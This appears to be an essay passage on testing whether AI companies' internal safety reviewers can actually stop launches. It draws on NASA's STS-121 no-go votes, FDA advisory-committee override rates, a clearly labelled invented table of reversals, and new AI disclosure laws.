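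The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 wording, which people still quote, on April 17, 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence." The definition no longer includes incentives, though the guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them. The older list may be better for AI companies, because a safety reviewer can report to a separate boss, and so look independent, while holding shares whose value depends on the launch.

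No one can use the new guidance to force a bank to do anything, let alone an AI company. The regulators say they will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, and they exclude generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so quickly. They also accept that an "urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before it is fully validated, as long as the bank considers limits on its use or closer monitoring. That exception is reasonable for a bank in a crisis, but a company in a race can describe almost any launch as urgent. Google relaxed its review of Bard because Bard was an "experiment."

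### Vetoes, dates, dismissals and data

Other tests check whether reviewers work under conditions that would let an objection succeed, most obviously whether they have a veto. Biddle and colleagues are right to ask whether an office has ever used its veto, but the answer is hard to interpret. Reviewers may never refuse anything because product teams fix problems first, or because they expect a refusal to end their careers. A company can also grant a veto with little risk to its plans by choosing reviewers who won't use it, or by setting the threshold for review so high that few products reach them.

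Another test is to compare the date of the review with the date leaders committed to the plan, since Majumdar and colleagues wanted red teams to challenge a plan before anyone approved it. But leaders can commit without announcing a date. A company could leave the official launch date open until the review ends while its engineers, marketers and suppliers all work toward an unofficial one.

Reviewers also need protection from dismissal. The U.S. Department of Justice has prosecutors ask about turnover among compliance staff and whether those staff report directly to the board. High turnover can be a warning sign, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and a company can remove troublesome reviewers without firing any. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so it could remove a member by not reappointing them. DeepMind's health reviewers lost their role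 when the company reorganized.

Finally, reviewers can't object to what they don't know about. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need in time, and whether the company spends far more on technology to find business than to find risks. They also ask whether executives sit in when compliance staff meet the directors, since people may hold back in front of their bosses. A company can pass a simple test of access by handing over everything the night before the meeting. A record of which documents or resources reviewers requested and did not get would be more telling, though it would still miss files they had no reason to know existed.

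### Two no-go votes at NASA

Another proposal is a public log of every decision to go ahead against a reviewer's recommendation, with the leaders' reasons. Feffer and colleagues wanted something similar for red teams. In June 2006, before the space shuttle Discovery's STS-121 flight, NASA showed what an entry might contain.

Three years earlier, foam had fallen off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and made a hole in its wing. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. By 2006 NASA had removed some foam from its tanks, but 37 foam-covered brackets called ice-frost ramps remained. NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic," meaning that over about 100 flights, foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage (Harwood 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). No shuttle had flown with a system in that category.

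At the end of a two-day readiness review, about 20 senior officials voted on whether to launch the shuttle, according to Kestenbaum (2006). The chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted no. Both had to sign a certificate, and both crossed out the words saying they concurred with the mission. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." Both added that they would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for rescue. Reporters were quoting the notes within three days, and the notes appear in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006).

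NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and gave his reasons at a press briefing the same day, transcribed in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). "Advisors advise," he said, while the administrator has to decide. He didn't believe the danger was "probable," because the shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps and had never lost a vehicle to them. He wanted to fly only a few more times before engineers had a better design, and to finish the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010. He accepted that another major accident would end the program.

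The review looks bad on the timing test only if the test uses the date the decision was first announced. Officials set the July 1 launch date at the review, so a check of official dates would find nothing wrong. But SpaceNews reported that Griffin had announced in April that the shuttle would fly that summer with the ramps unchanged. Engineers had tried a new design, and a large piece of it blew off in a wind tunnel. O'Connor and Scolese had opposed keeping the old ramps at that point too, according to Spaceflight Now. When they voted at the review, they were objecting to a decision Griffin had announced two months earlier.

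Even so, the review was probably not theater, and Griffin's reasons are the best evidence. He said he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on the shuttle if they could not have sheltered on the station. So a serious objection to that part of the plan, such as evidence that the station could not support nine people for long enough, might have changed his mind. The plan did have a weak point, because a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that launching one would be a tough call.

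An override with recorded reasons therefore need not be theater, because others can learn from specific reasons what objection would have been enough. Critics can also check those reasons against what happens. After the launch, photographs would show how much foam had come off, and Griffin could not claim to have expected something else. But someone who reads only that executives "carefully considered all feedback" can't tell what might have changed their minds.

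The objectors also affected who made the decision. The shuttle program manager, Wayne Hale, said the rating put the risk above what he could accept on his own, so the decision had to go to the top of the agency. O'Connor said he voted no partly to ensure this. An AI company could copy this rule by moving a launch decision from the product's managers to the board when a reviewer formally objects.

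Recorded reasons still can't prove that the leader acted on them, since anyone can write a plausible justification for a decision made on other grounds. Griffin openly gave the schedule as one of his reasons, which counts in his favor because a person inventing excuses might have left it out. Discovery flew that July and returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence of who was right, because a danger that would probably appear at some point in 100 flights would most likely not appear in any one of them.

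The case also shows how a log could mislead. The two men had voted no but declined to appeal, and O'Connor conceded that this looked contradictory. At the briefing, Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, mentioned their votes but also said that "really no one objects" to the decision to fly. A log of only final positions would show agreement, while a log of the votes would show two objections but still leave out the engineers below the voting officials. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (NASASpaceflight, 2006) reports that a propulsion group from three NASA centers had also judged the risk unacceptable.

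Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissenter receives the manager's decision in writing and can appeal it as far as the agency's administrator. The decision also goes into the project's records. NASA renamed the process Formal Dissent in 2020 (NASA, 2023).

A company would find it harder to be so open. Its lawyers would worry that each entry could become evidence in a lawsuit, and might ask reviewers to write "concern" instead of "recommend against." If Jen Gennai removed the recommendation to block Bard, as some people told reporters she did, Google would have had no override to log.

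### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

One override, however well recorded, doesn't show how often decision-makers reject advice. That rate is easier to estimate at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a drug. The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice, and the committee usually votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the advice, but the law requires nearly all the meetings to be public, so anyone can compare the votes with the FDA's decisions.

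In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared the FDA's decisions with its advisory committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes and against the other 36 (12%).

This overall rate is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because committees mostly voted yes. If an AI company's reviewers approved 95% of launches and its leaders launched everything, the leaders would agree with the reviewers 95% of the time, even though no objection had ever succeeded. Cases in which the advisers said no are more informative. The FDA eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against.

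But it would be unfair to call all 20 of these approvals overrides. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. In 700 days, a manufacturer could have run another trial and answered the committee's objection. The FDA usually did not ask the committee again, so nobody knows whether its members would have changed their minds. Committees voted a second time on eight drugs and switched from no to yes on six of them. For two other drugs, the cancer treatments selinexor and olaparib, advisers had voted to wait for trial results, and the FDA approved the drugs before the results came in.

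The result also depends on how long one follows the decisions. A year after the votes, the FDA had approved 12% of the new drugs that advisers opposed and had not approved 15% of those they supported, so it looked slightly more cautious than its advisers. By November 2022 those figures were 33% and 3%, and it looked much more permissive. This may explain why *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which followed decisions for one year, found that the FDA tended to be stricter than its advisers when they disagreed.

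Even a high rate of agreement doesn't establish influence. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, correctly guessed what it would do, or sat on a committee the FDA had organized to get the answer it wanted. The same explanations are possible when an AI company chooses its own reviewers.

An agency can also keep its rate of agreement with advisers high by consulting them less often. The FDA's meetings with its advisers fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal to protect its reputation. The number may also have fallen because meetings take a lot of time and money. Whatever the reason, an agreement rate based only on reviewed cases doesn't account for cases that reviewers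 never see.

Advisers aren't always more cautious than the agency they advise. Gardner (2026) reported in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* that in July 2026 a committee supported a drug that the FDA had already rejected twice and that the agency's own scientists still doubted. If the FDA had refused the drug again, the decision would have counted as a disagreement with its advisers, even though the agency would not have ignored any safety warning.

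### An invented count of reversals

Suppose an AI company kept records as good as the FDA's. In one year it planned 60 launches, and its reviewers objected to 15 of them. Some plans then changed significantly, for example by being delayed or losing a feature.

| | Launches | Changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers objected | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Reviewers did not object | 45 | 9 | 20% |

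A company changed six of the 15 launches that drew internal objections, or 40%. It also changed 20% of its other launches, because engineers found bugs, suppliers ran late or executives lost interest. If the 15 launches would have changed at that same rate without any objection, three would have changed anyway. The objections would then account for only three of the six changes.

Even those three could be due to chance. If objections had no effect and the 15 changes were spread at random over the 60 launches, there would be about a 12% chance that six or more fell among the launches reviewers opposed. Several years of records would help, but they wouldn't fix the more serious problems with this comparison.

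Anticipatory correction is a change that a team makes before review because it expects an objection. Suppose that ten teams did this, so reviewers had nothing left to object to. These launches appear as unchanged in the bottom row of the table because the company compared the launched product with the plan that reviewers saw, which already included the changes. The comparison therefore misses ten improvements that the review caused.

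Better records can make this worse. If the company compared each launch with the team's first draft, the ten launches would count as changed, and the bottom row would rise from 9 to 19 of 45, or 42%. Objections would seem to make no difference. The comparison makes sense only if someone finds out why each team changed its plan. Moving the ten launches into the top row gives 16 changes among the 25 launches that reviewers opposed or would have opposed (64%), against 9 among the remaining 35 (26%).

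Companies could abuse this argument, because any team can say that it had the reviewers in mind. Messages from the time would help test that claim, and so would checking whether teams began making such changes only after the review existed. Anticipating review can also lead teams to describe a product so that reviewers won't notice the problem.

A company can also stage objections. Suppose managers already intend to change nine launches for their own reasons, and they ask reviewers to object formally to five of them. The share of launches changed would rise to 11 of 20, or 55%, among those with a formal objection and fall to 4 of 40, or 10%, among the rest. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 45, even though the company changed the same launches it would have changed anyway. Reviewers can produce a similar effect without any dishonesty if they stop raising objections they expect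 to lose. If they had kept quiet about six of their nine failures, their success rate would have been 6 of 9, or 67%.

The third distortion is that good reviewers object mostly to risky launches, which may be more likely to change anyway because engineers and lawyers also worry about them. Suppose that 30 of the 60 launches were risky and that half of these changed, both among those a reviewer objected to and among the rest, while none of the 30 routine launches changed. If reviewers objected to 12 risky launches and 3 routine ones, 6 of those 15 would change. The other 45 would include 18 risky launches, of which 9 would change. These are the 40% and 20% rates in the table, even though the objections had no effect.

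The bias can also run the other way. The riskiest launch of the year may be the one the chief executive cares about most, so reviewers could lose on that launch while winning on small features. Comparing launches of similar risk and value would remove some of this bias, but a company may have only one flagship launch a year and so nothing to compare it with.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a change and how long it must last. A new disclaimer shouldn't count as much as a cancelled product, and a reversal can lapse, as Axon's promise about face recognition did after six and a half years. The company could make the test more reliable by saving a dated copy of each plan when the project starts and another just before the review. This would take almost no effort and would let people who weren't involved judge how much had changed.

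### What the new laws would show

Outsiders need records to do this counting, and new laws require companies to disclose some. OpenAI's framework for California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models requires the company to write down why it considers each covered model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Like Griffin's explanation of his decision, those conditions are valuable because they show people what could change a decision.

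The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification, but OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish them or to say when its leadership rejects one. It puts its assessment results in a report on the model and publishes details in its system cards. Under the EU code, companies send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so regulators may learn more than the public does. A system card could still describe the risks thoroughly without disclosing that the company's own advisers had opposed the launch. OpenAI could make an override visible by adding one sentence to the card that states what the group recommended and whether leadership followed it.

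The disclosures also cover only very large dangers. OpenAI's framework deals with severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation, but it mainly has in mind things like influence operations, and it calls its approach exploratory. The objections to GPT-4o's flattery, to erotic chat and to Meta's chatbot rules would probably fall outside that scope.

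New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California already requires published frameworks, allows 15 days for incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. A published framework can help outsiders apply the tests of power if it states who makes the final decision. An incident report comes too late to show how a review worked, but it gives investigators a reason to look for earlier warnings, and protected employees may be able to help find them.

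Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about internal dissent will depend on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will find nothing wrong with an override at OpenAI, because its rules allow leadership to reject the advisory group's advice. If they also counted the group's objections, read the answers and compared early plans with final ones, they could produce figures like the FDA's. Companies would probably adapt to that too, perhaps by asking reviewers to raise doubts in conversation before writing anything down.
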